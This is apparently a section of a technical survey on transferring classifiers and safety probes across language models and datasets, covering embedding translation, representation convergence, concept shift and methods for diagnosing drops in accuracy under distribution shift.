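The two probes can disagree on a text only if its score is close to the boundary or changes by a large amount. If e is 0.1 and 5% of texts score within 0.5 of the boundary, the probes disagree on at most 9% of texts. If 25% of texts are that close, the limit is 29%. The difference e can be large when the models differ on the concepts in the bank, or when the bank's probes are nearly identical. The bound compares the new probe only with the old one, so it doesn't account for the old probe's errors.

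Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred them to other models without using labels from those models. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Concept | Qwen-7B (source) | Qwen-3B | Mistral-7B | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
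| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The sentiment probe transferred to Mistral, a model from a different family, with almost no loss in performance. The probe for jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) was nearly perfect on the source model but lost most of its usefulness on Mistral. For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes did at least as well as new ones trained on 500 labelled examples from the target model. AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks texts, so a developer might still need to choose a new classification threshold.

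Lee and Kondor also used the transferred probe bank to change Mistral's behaviour. They sampled eight answers to each prompt and used the bank to pick one. The share of harmful requests that Mistral complied with fell from 73.8% to 58.4%, while it refused 5% of harmless requests.

Transfer through the quotient can lose a concept that lies outside the bank. Lee and Kondor measure coverage by the in-span fraction, the share of a probe's squared length that lies in the span of the bank's weights. For a privacy-violation probe, this fraction was 0.014. Moving that probe to Mistral through the quotient gave an AUROC of 0.677, while a linear map fitted to the full representations gave 0.929. The full map also did better on other concepts outside the bank, by 1 to 13 percentage points.

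Lee and Kondor regard the quotient's poor result as useful, because the developer can tell from it that the bank doesn't cover the concept. They call a concept a "silent failure" if its in-span fraction is below 0.05 but the full map still moves it to all three target models with an AUROC of at least 0.75. Five of the 21 concepts met this definition. The term is misleading, since the probes for these concepts worked, though the developer had no reason to expect that before checking the labels.

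The choice of unlabelled text also affects whether a probe transfers. Aligning the models on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, was enough to move the sentiment probe but not the safety probes. Moving the safety probes required text about safety, because film reviews hardly vary in the directions those probes use.

### Translating embeddings without paired texts

Lee and Kondor's method requires running both models on the same texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method without this requirement. It takes one model's embeddings of one set of texts and another model's embeddings of a different set, and learns to translate both into a shared space and back. The translations must be hard for a discriminator to distinguish from real embeddings and must preserve the similarities between pairs of embeddings. A round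 trip must also return each embedding to where it started.

They trained on a million passages per model, drawn from search questions and Wikipedia answers, and kept the best of several runs because training was unstable. For each test passage, they checked whether its translated embedding was closer to the correct embedding than to any other in a set of 8,192. Across 14 pairings of models built on different base networks, this was true for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pairing. In the six pairings where both models came from the same base network, the untranslated embeddings already matched at least 99% of the time, so those results are little evidence of a hidden common geometry.

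Several transport methods had an easier task because they received both models' embeddings of the same passages and only had to pair them up. Gromov-Wasserstein matching was the best of these on the 14 harder pairings, but its accuracy rounded to zero. Its average rank for the right embedding was between 2,664 and 3,888, compared with about 4,096 for random guessing. The distances therefore contained some information, but too little for that algorithm to find the matches. vec2vec had far more data and could learn nonlinear maps.

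A high average similarity did not guarantee correct matches on new kinds of text. On the original test, one translator between the models GTR and E5 produced embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction, and the right passage ranked first 84% of the time. On hospital records, the similarity was almost unchanged at 0.82, but the right record ranked first only 1% of the time. Medical records probably lie close together, so an error of the same size is enough to match the wrong patient's record. A classifier could still work if that patient has the same disease, so preserving a text's label can be easier than identifying the text. Jha and colleagues found that translated embeddings often reveal such attributes.

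### Do models share a common geometry?

Jha and colleagues interpret their success as support for a strong form of the Platonic representation hypothesis. In the original hypothesis, Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even across images and text. If this is right, maps between models should become easier to find over time.

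Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the evidence depended on how researchers measured similarity. Many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions, even when two representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which inputs were paired and recomputed the whole statistic, including the search over layers. They then counted only similarity above what shuffling produced.

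After this correction, the convergence in global measures largely disappeared. Inputs still had similar neighbours across models, including between image and text models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. Measures of shared neighbours have a much lower baseline than global measures. If each input has 10 neighbours among 1,000 others, unrelated models share 1% of them on average, regardless of model size.

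*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity of language models with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that compares all the pairwise similarities in two spaces. Trained models had a CKA of 0.612 with one another, while randomly initialised ones had 0.864. Untrained networks have learned nothing about toxicity or sentiment, so their similarity must come from their shared design and is no reason to expect a probe to transfer.

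These findings do not rule out a common structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the local and global measures differ both in scale and in what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. Methods that depend on distances being equal in both spaces, including rotations and Gromov-Wasserstein matching, seem less reliable across models in general. Linear maps fitted to paired texts are less affected because they can stretch a space. The transfer from Qwen to Mistral shows that these maps can work well for several labels.

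### A new dataset in the same model

When a developer keeps the model and changes only the dataset, both domains share one embedding space, so the map between them is the identity and doesn't need to be estimated. A linear probe can still fail, because it reduces each embedding to a single score, and texts with different labels can get the same score.

Suppose that harmful and harmless requests are equally common in the training data, and that 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones mention a weapon. A probe that detects weapon words is right 95% of the time. In a second dataset, perhaps questions from crime novelists, half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones mention a weapon, so the same probe is right 50% of the time. The model has not changed, and people would still label each request the same way.

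Standard safety datasets contain such shortcuts. Lee and Kondor tested classifiers that use only word frequencies. These did well on some of the datasets when the same telling words appeared in the training and test data, but much worse when the test data lacked them. A probe trained on such data could learn the same shortcut, as the phishing filter learned to rely on the word "enron".

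## When the labelling rule changes: concept shift and how much of real failure it explains

The probe that relied on weapon words failed even though people would have labelled every request the same way in both datasets. Under concept shift the labels change, so even a classifier that has learned the source labelling rule perfectly can give wrong answers in the target domain. Sometimes this happens because a definition changes, as in the flu complications example, but often the definitions stay the same and the cause is a variable missing from the data.

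### An unrecorded variable

Suppose a patient's record x contains age and cholesterol, but not whether the patient smokes. Call the missing variable u, with u = 1 for smokers. Among patients with one particular record, 90% of the smokers and 10% of the non-smokers are ill, at both the source hospital and the target hospital. At the source hospital 80% of these patients smoke, and at the target hospital 20% do. Averaging over u gives

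P_s(y = 1|x) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P_t(y = 1|x) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

The best label for this record is "ill" at the source hospital and "healthy" at the target hospital. A classifier that follows the source rule misclassifies 26% of these patients at the source and 74% at the target.

Smoking does the same harm at both hospitals. If the record included u, the developer could train a classifier on x and u, and it would be wrong 10% of the time at either hospital. The difference in smoking would then be an ordinary covariate shift.

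Unlabelled target inputs cannot reveal the problem, because the patients at the two hospitals may have exactly the same ages and cholesterol levels. A domain classifier then does no better than chance, every importance weight is 1, and the identity map aligns the inputs perfectly. The two-worlds argument therefore applies to ordinary situations like this one.

More source data do not help either. With 100 source patients who share this record, the estimate of P_s(y = 1|x) has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. With 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.44 points, but the estimate still converges on 0.74, which is the wrong probability for the target.

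If the same change happens at every x, the proportion of ill patients falls from 74% to 26%, and no aligning map can preserve the labels. But concept shift can also leave the class proportions unchanged. Suppose the probability of illness falls from 0.74 to 0.26 for the younger half of the patients and rises from 0.26 to 0.74 for the older half. Half of all patients are then ill at each hospital. A map that exchanges the younger patients with the older ones would preserve the labels, but the inputs give the developer no reason to choose it over the identity.

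### What a few target labels buy

Target labels are direct evidence about the new rule. If the developer obtains diagnoses for nine target patients with the record above, there is a 94% chance that most are healthy, in which case a majority vote gives the right label.

Those nine labels correct the rule for one record. If there are 1,000 different records and the rule can change separately for each, the developer needs thousands of labels and gains nothing from the source. Statisticians who study this problem, which they usually call posterior drift, therefore assume limits on how the rule can change.

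One restriction is that the more likely label stays the same at every x. Wang and Ning (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, describe a model of this kind by Cai and Wei, which requires

|P_s(1|x) − ½| ≥ C · |P_t(1|x) − ½|^γ

for some constants C and γ. Where the target labels are clear, the source labels must be reasonably clear too. A change from 0.74 to 0.60 fits this model, but a change from 0.74 to 0.26 does not, because the more likely label flips.

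Wang and Ning allow the label to flip, as long as the decision boundary moves in a simple way. Let G_s be the region where the source domain's Bayes classifier assigns label 1, and G_t the same region for the target. They assume that

G_t ≈ h(G_s, θ)

where h is a known type of transformation, such as a shift or a rotation, and θ is a short list of unknown numbers. The two regions may differ slightly, by at most a distance δ. For example, suppose that the risk of illness rises with age and that the source classifier calls patients over 50 ill. If fewer target patients smoke, the right threshold might be 65. The developer then has to learn one number from the target labels, however complicated the source classifier was to train.

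The method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the source data.
2. Split the labelled target examples into two halves.
3. On the first half, find the θ that gives the moved classifier the fewest mistakes. Also train a new classifier on these examples alone.
4. On the second half, compare the moved classifier, the new classifier and the original one, and keep whichever makes the fewest mistakes.

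The last step protects against negative transfer, in which source data make the result worse, but the protection is weak when there are few labels. If the developer has 40 target labels, 20 are left for the comparison, and an error rate of 26% measured on 20 examples has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With that much uncertainty, the developer can reject a classifier that is wrong 74% of the time, but not one that is five points worse than its rivals.

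This assumption is similar to assuming that a label-preserving map exists, but it is weaker. Only the decision boundary has to move according to h, so the probabilities on either side of it can change freely. The developer still has to choose h from knowledge of the problem, and target labels are essential for the same reason as in Chen and Feng's result on tilted boundaries.

### Measuring concept shift when the inputs do not overlap

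The obvious way to measure concept shift is to average |P_s(1|x) − P_t(1|x)| over the inputs, as in the bound by Zhao and colleagues. This average compares the two labelling rules at the same x, so it has no definite value when some target inputs lie outside the source support.

Chen and Xia compare the rules at matched pairs of inputs instead. They first compute the entropic transport coupling γ* between the source and target inputs, using plain distance as the cost. The covariate shift, S_cov, is the minimum of the transport cost plus the entropy term. The concept shift is the average difference between the label distributions of matched inputs:

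S_cpt = average over pairs (x, x′) from γ* of W₁( P_s(y|x), P_t(y|x′) )

For labels 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance W₁ here is |P_s(1|x) − P_t(1|x′)|. Every pair in the coupling has one point in the source support and one in the target support, and entropic regularisation makes the coupling unique, so S_cpt always has a definite value. An earlier version, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), contrasts the two approaches as "point" and "pair" shifts.

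Chen and Xia then prove that

ε_t(h) ≤ ε_s(h) + L_h L′ S_cov + L S_cpt

Here ε is an average loss. L_h limits how fast the model's output can change with the input, L′ limits how fast the loss changes with that output, and L limits how fast the loss changes with the true label. A classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has no finite L_h, so for classification the bound applies to models that output a smooth score.

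The proof pairs source and target examples by drawing matched inputs from γ*, then drawing their labels so that the labels differ as little as possible on average. Moving from the source example to the target example changes the loss by at most L_h L′ times the distance between the inputs plus L times the difference between the labels. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound. Unlike the older bounds, it has no term for the best error that a single classifier could achieve in both domains.

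The size of S_cpt depends on the matching, however. Suppose the old sensor gave a healthy patient a reading of 0 and an ill patient a reading of 4. The table shows three replacement sensors, with very little entropic regularisation:

| True map | New readings (healthy, ill) | Cheapest matching | S_cpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 3 | 3 and 7 | Healthy with healthy | About 0 |
| x + 5 | 5 and 9 | A tie, so half each way | ½ |
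| 7 − x | 7 and 3 | Healthy with ill | About 1 |

A label-preserving map exists in all three cases, yet the measured concept shift ranges from none to the maximum. The two matchings tie because pairing 0 with 5 and 4 with 9 gives a total distance of 5 + 5 = 10, and pairing 0 with 9 and 4 with 5 gives 9 + 1 = 10. Changing the units for age and cholesterol can also change which patients are paired.

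The proof works for any coupling, so a different matching gives another valid bound with a different split between the two shifts. For the sensor that counts down, the matching with the smallest average distance has a distance of 3 and a concept shift of 1, while the true map has an average distance of 4 and a concept shift of 0. S_cpt therefore depends on the chosen distance as well as the domains, and a map that preserves the labels may exist even when S_cpt is large.

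Estimating S_cpt also requires labelled target data. The estimate averages the difference between the observed labels of matched examples, which overstates the shift when labels are noisy. In the smoking example, the true difference is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, but labels drawn from the two hospitals differ about 62% of the time. If the probability were 0.74 at both hospitals, there would be no shift, but the labels would still differ 38% of the time. Chen and Xia prove an upper bound on this bias, but for labels this noisy the bound is 0.88, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The estimate is accurate when the input nearly determines the label.

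### The enzyme experiment

Chen and Xia tested the bound on data from a public competition to predict the transition temperatures of enzymes, a measure of their stability. The task is regression, not classification. The data contain 9,000 samples from 180 enzyme families, and thousands of competitors had struggled to predict the temperatures for new families. After a preliminary training run, Chen and Xia used the 60 families with the smallest error as the source and each of the other 120 as a separate target. They trained a small neural network on 20 input features.

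Across the 120 targets, the estimated bound was mostly just above the actual error, and the two rose and fell together. The concept-shift term was large, and Chen and Xia conclude that the competition was so hard because the labelling rule differed between families.

That conclusion is plausible, since 20 features are unlikely to capture everything that makes an enzyme stable. But it is based on the sizes of the terms in an upper bound, and those sizes need not match each term's share of the actual error. Noise in the temperatures would also inflate the concept term. Choosing the easiest families as the source also makes the others look more different than a random choice would.

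The bound followed the error closely on images of coloured handwritten digits. On a harder task, recognising objects in several artistic styles, it was much too high, though it still moved in the same direction as the error.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy into three parts

A more direct approach is to divide the observed drop in a classifier's performance between the two kinds of shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this with a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). The method needs labelled examples from both domains, though fewer from the target than training a new classifier would need.

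Fix a classifier, and let R_s(x) and R_t(x) be its chance of a mistake at x under the source and target labelling rules. The drop in performance is

ε_t − ε_s = E_t[R_t(x)] − E_s[R_s(x)]

Comparing R_s with R_t makes sense only at inputs that occur in both domains. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared input distribution, which is large only where both domains put substantial probability:

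P_c(x) ∝ P_s(x) P_t(x) / (P_s(x) + P_t(x))

Write E_c for an average over this distribution. Adding and subtracting E_c[R_s] and E_c[R_t] splits the drop into three terms:

ε_t − ε_s = (E_c[R_s] − E_s[R_s]) + E_c[R_t − R_s] + (E_t[R_t] − E_c[R_t])

The first term is positive if the inputs that the domains share are harder than the average source input. The middle term holds the inputs fixed and changes only the labelling rule, so it is the part due to concept shift. The last term is positive if the classifier does worse on inputs that are rare or absent in the source.

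Suppose the source patients are half young and half middle-aged, and the target patients are half middle-aged and half old. In the source, the classifier misclassifies 10% of the young patients and 20% of the middle-aged ones, for an average error of 15%. In the target, it misclassifies 30% of the middle-aged patients and 50% of the old ones, for an average error of 40%. Only the middle-aged group is shared. The first term is 20 − 15 = 5 points, the middle term is 30 − 20 = 10, and the last term is 40 − 30 = 10, which add up to the drop of 25 points.

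With many features, the shared group is harder to see, so the method trains a domain classifier. If the two samples are equally large, the right weight for each example is proportional to the probability that it came from the other domain. These probabilities never exceed 1, whereas importance weights can be very large.

Each term suggests a different remedy. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, recommends importance weighting or a similar method when the first term is large, new features or new target data when the middle one is, and labels for the unfamiliar inputs when the last one is. Cai and colleagues tried all three on American census data, where the task was to predict whether a person has a job:

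| Source and target | Largest cause of the drop | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | Labelling rule | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| People up to 25 only, to all ages | Unfamiliar inputs | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, to all ages | Input distribution | Reweight the source | 69% to 80% |

The first row shows the same problem as the smoking example, but in real data. People in Maryland are more educated on average than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment, so leaving education out of the model's inputs makes P(y|x) differ between the states. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to the 70% that the original model had achieved in West Virginia, without any training data from Maryland. Cai and colleagues removed the variable themselves, so the result shows that the method can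 find a known cause, but it is weaker evidence of how often such causes occur.

They also used DISDE to study a failure of domain-adversarial training. The task was to classify land use from satellite images, with those from before 2013 as the source and those from 2016 onwards as the target. Domain-adversarial training did no better on the target than ordinary training. When applied to the learned features instead of the raw images, DISDE attributed less of the performance drop to changes in the feature distribution under domain-adversarial training than under ordinary training, but much more to changes in P(y|features). The theory of invariant representations predicts that this trade-off can occur.

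The division is imperfect. The labelling rule may also have changed for the old patients in the example, but there are no source data to compare them with, so the whole 10 points count as an input effect. Conversely, if the domain classifier misses a real difference between the inputs, part of the effect of that difference is counted in the middle term. The middle term also measures harm to one classifier, so it is negative when a large change in P(y|x) happens to favour that classifier's predictions.

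### How often concept shift is to blame

Liu, Wang and colleagues applied DISDE on a larger scale with WhyShift, a collection of tabular datasets with natural shifts. The 2023 conference version of their paper, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, reports tests of 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations, using five datasets on income, public health insurance, moving house, taxi journeys and road accidents. For each of seven source and target pairs, the table gives the drop in accuracy for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The last column is the R² of a straight-line fit between source and target accuracy over all the configurations.

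| Task | Source to target | Drop (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
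| Health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair by resampling people from one state, because they found few natural examples in which covariate shift dominated. In the two rows where covariate shift dominates, a model that is more accurate on the source is usually more accurate on the target too. In the other rows, source accuracy predicts target accuracy poorly, so someone who chooses a model by its held-out source score can easily choose the wrong one.

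Liu and colleagues also examined 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift was the main cause in most of them. The paper's introduction gives the share as 80%, while its results report that concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs. But the pairs are far from independent, since many come from the same census and share a source state, and selecting pairs with large drops leaves out the cases where transfer worked. On older benchmarks that compare demographic groups, such as white men with non-white women, they found that a model trained on one group did nearly as well on the other as a model trained on that other group.

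The latest version, revised in August 2025, is *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods in 90,000 configurations, and again finds that concept shift is the most common kind. Methods designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings were chosen mattered more than the set of shifts a robust method was designed to handle.

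*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) seems to give a different answer. It compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, including predicting hospital readmission, loan repayment and voting. A well-tuned tree-based model's performance fell by anywhere from 1.25 points, for predicting income, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly. Across tasks and methods, the size of the drop correlated at about 0.7 with the change in class proportions, but had no clear relation to the paper's measures of covariate shift or concept shift.

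The two results are compatible because a change in P(y) is not a separate cause from the other two. In the smoking example, the change in the labelling rule reduces the proportion of ill patients from 74% to 26%. A study that measured only class proportions would record this as a large change in P(y), while DISDE would attribute the drop in performance to a change in P(y|x). Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in P(y), whether or not P(x|y) stays the same.

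Gardner and colleagues do offer one piece of evidence against concept shift. In what they call an exploratory finding, changes in the models' predictions were closely related to changes in P(x), and they suggest that covariate shift may explain the part of the drop that source accuracy and class proportions do not. But a fixed model's predictions can change only when its inputs do, whatever happens to the labels.

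No method tested in TableShift eliminated the drop in accuracy from source to target. The robust methods reduced it mainly by doing worse on the source, and the methods meant for label shift often lowered accuracy in both domains. But none of the methods had any information about the target, so the results do not show how well reweighting works when the developer knows the new class proportions.

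A better learning algorithm does not seem to solve the problem. TabPFN v2 is a neural network trained on a huge number of synthetic tables. Given a new dataset, it uses the labelled rows to predict the missing labels without further training. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, tested it on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift. Both TabPFN v2 and XGBoost were less accurate on the datasets with concept shift than on those with covariate shift. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 on both kinds, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. The comparison between the two kinds of shift is loose because they were tested on different tasks, which may not be equally hard. The result is still plausible, because training on many tables can teach a model which kinds of rules are likely but can't tell it which rule holds in Puerto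 Rico.

### Missing variables and the nature of tables

Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is so common in their data because tables leave out relevant information. A census row contains a few dozen facts about a person, but income also depends on the local economy, which differs between states. An image or a text usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. On this view, concept shift should be rarer in image and language tasks unless the labels are very noisy.

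The transfer from California to Puerto Rico supports the idea. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each place and used a small decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most, which was on college-educated people in business and education. Namkoong notes that these jobs depend on language and that the two places' official languages differ. A model trained in California with information about language did better in Puerto Rico than one trained without it. Nobody had left language out on purpose, whereas education was deliberately removed in the Maryland example.

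Two cases are too few to establish that missing variables explain most of the 169 pairs. Recording u turns a concept shift into a covariate shift, which helps only if the source contains enough examples of each value of u. The smoking example meets this condition, since weighting 10,000 source patients to match the target leaves an effective sample size of about 3,100. If every patient at the source hospital had been a smoker, recording u would show the developer why the classifier fails but provide no data to fix it.

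The labelling rule can also change in text and image tasks. Two people can disagree about the same newsletter, because the text of an email does not include its reader's tastes. "Desk chair" means different things in different parts of Office-31. If a classifier uses learned features that discard something relevant, that becomes an unrecorded variable, even if it was plainly visible in the original image. The satellite experiment probably shows this effect. Tables may therefore be the clearest case of a general problem, though these studies include no comparable survey of image and text tasks to show how much rarer it is there.

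### Checks before relying on a transferred classifier

A developer can run four checks, of which the first three need few or no target labels.

Overlap is the first thing to check because a domain classifier makes it easy. If that classifier separates the domains almost perfectly, transfer depends entirely on the map or on extrapolation. This can be a false alarm if the classifier is separating the domains by an irrelevant detail, such as the format of a hospital's dates. Good overlap does not show whether the labelling rule has changed. In the smoking example, the overlap is perfect and the transferred classifier is wrong 74% of the time.

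The developer can compare the share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to each class with an outside figure, such as a published disease rate. If the classifier calls 74% of patients ill and the true figure is 26%, at least 48% of its labels are wrong. The developer cannot tell from a mismatch whether P(x|y) or P(y|x) has stayed the same, and the two cases need different corrections. A match is only weak evidence that the labels are right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. When the younger and older patients exchange their risks, the classifier's proportions match the true ones exactly.

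The third check extends the idea behind WOMP to different kinds of method. The developer builds several versions of the classifier, such as one with no map, one with a linear map and one with aligned features, and compares their predictions on the target inputs. If two versions disagree on 30% of the inputs, at least one of them must have a target error of 15% or more. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if the labelling rule has changed but the inputs have not, methods that find the smallest change will all leave the classifier as it was and give the same wrong answers.

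Only the fourth check, a small random sample of labelled target examples, tests the labelling rule itself. If the classifier makes no mistakes on 60 such examples, the developer can rule out a target error above 5% with 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues found that a small labelled target sample was very useful for choosing between models. The developer should use separate examples to choose a model and to estimate its error, because the chosen model's score on the first set will overstate its accuracy.

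A sample of this size can miss a failure confined to a small group. If the classifier is always wrong about a group that makes up 1% of patients, there is a 55% chance that none of them appears among the 60. Extra labels are therefore most useful where the domain classifier finds few similar source examples or where the alternative maps disagree. These extra cases can bias the overall error estimate unless the developer leaves them out or weights them correctly. The labels describe the target only at the time of collection, so a developer who expects smoking rates or spammers' habits to keep changing needs to take new samples regularly.
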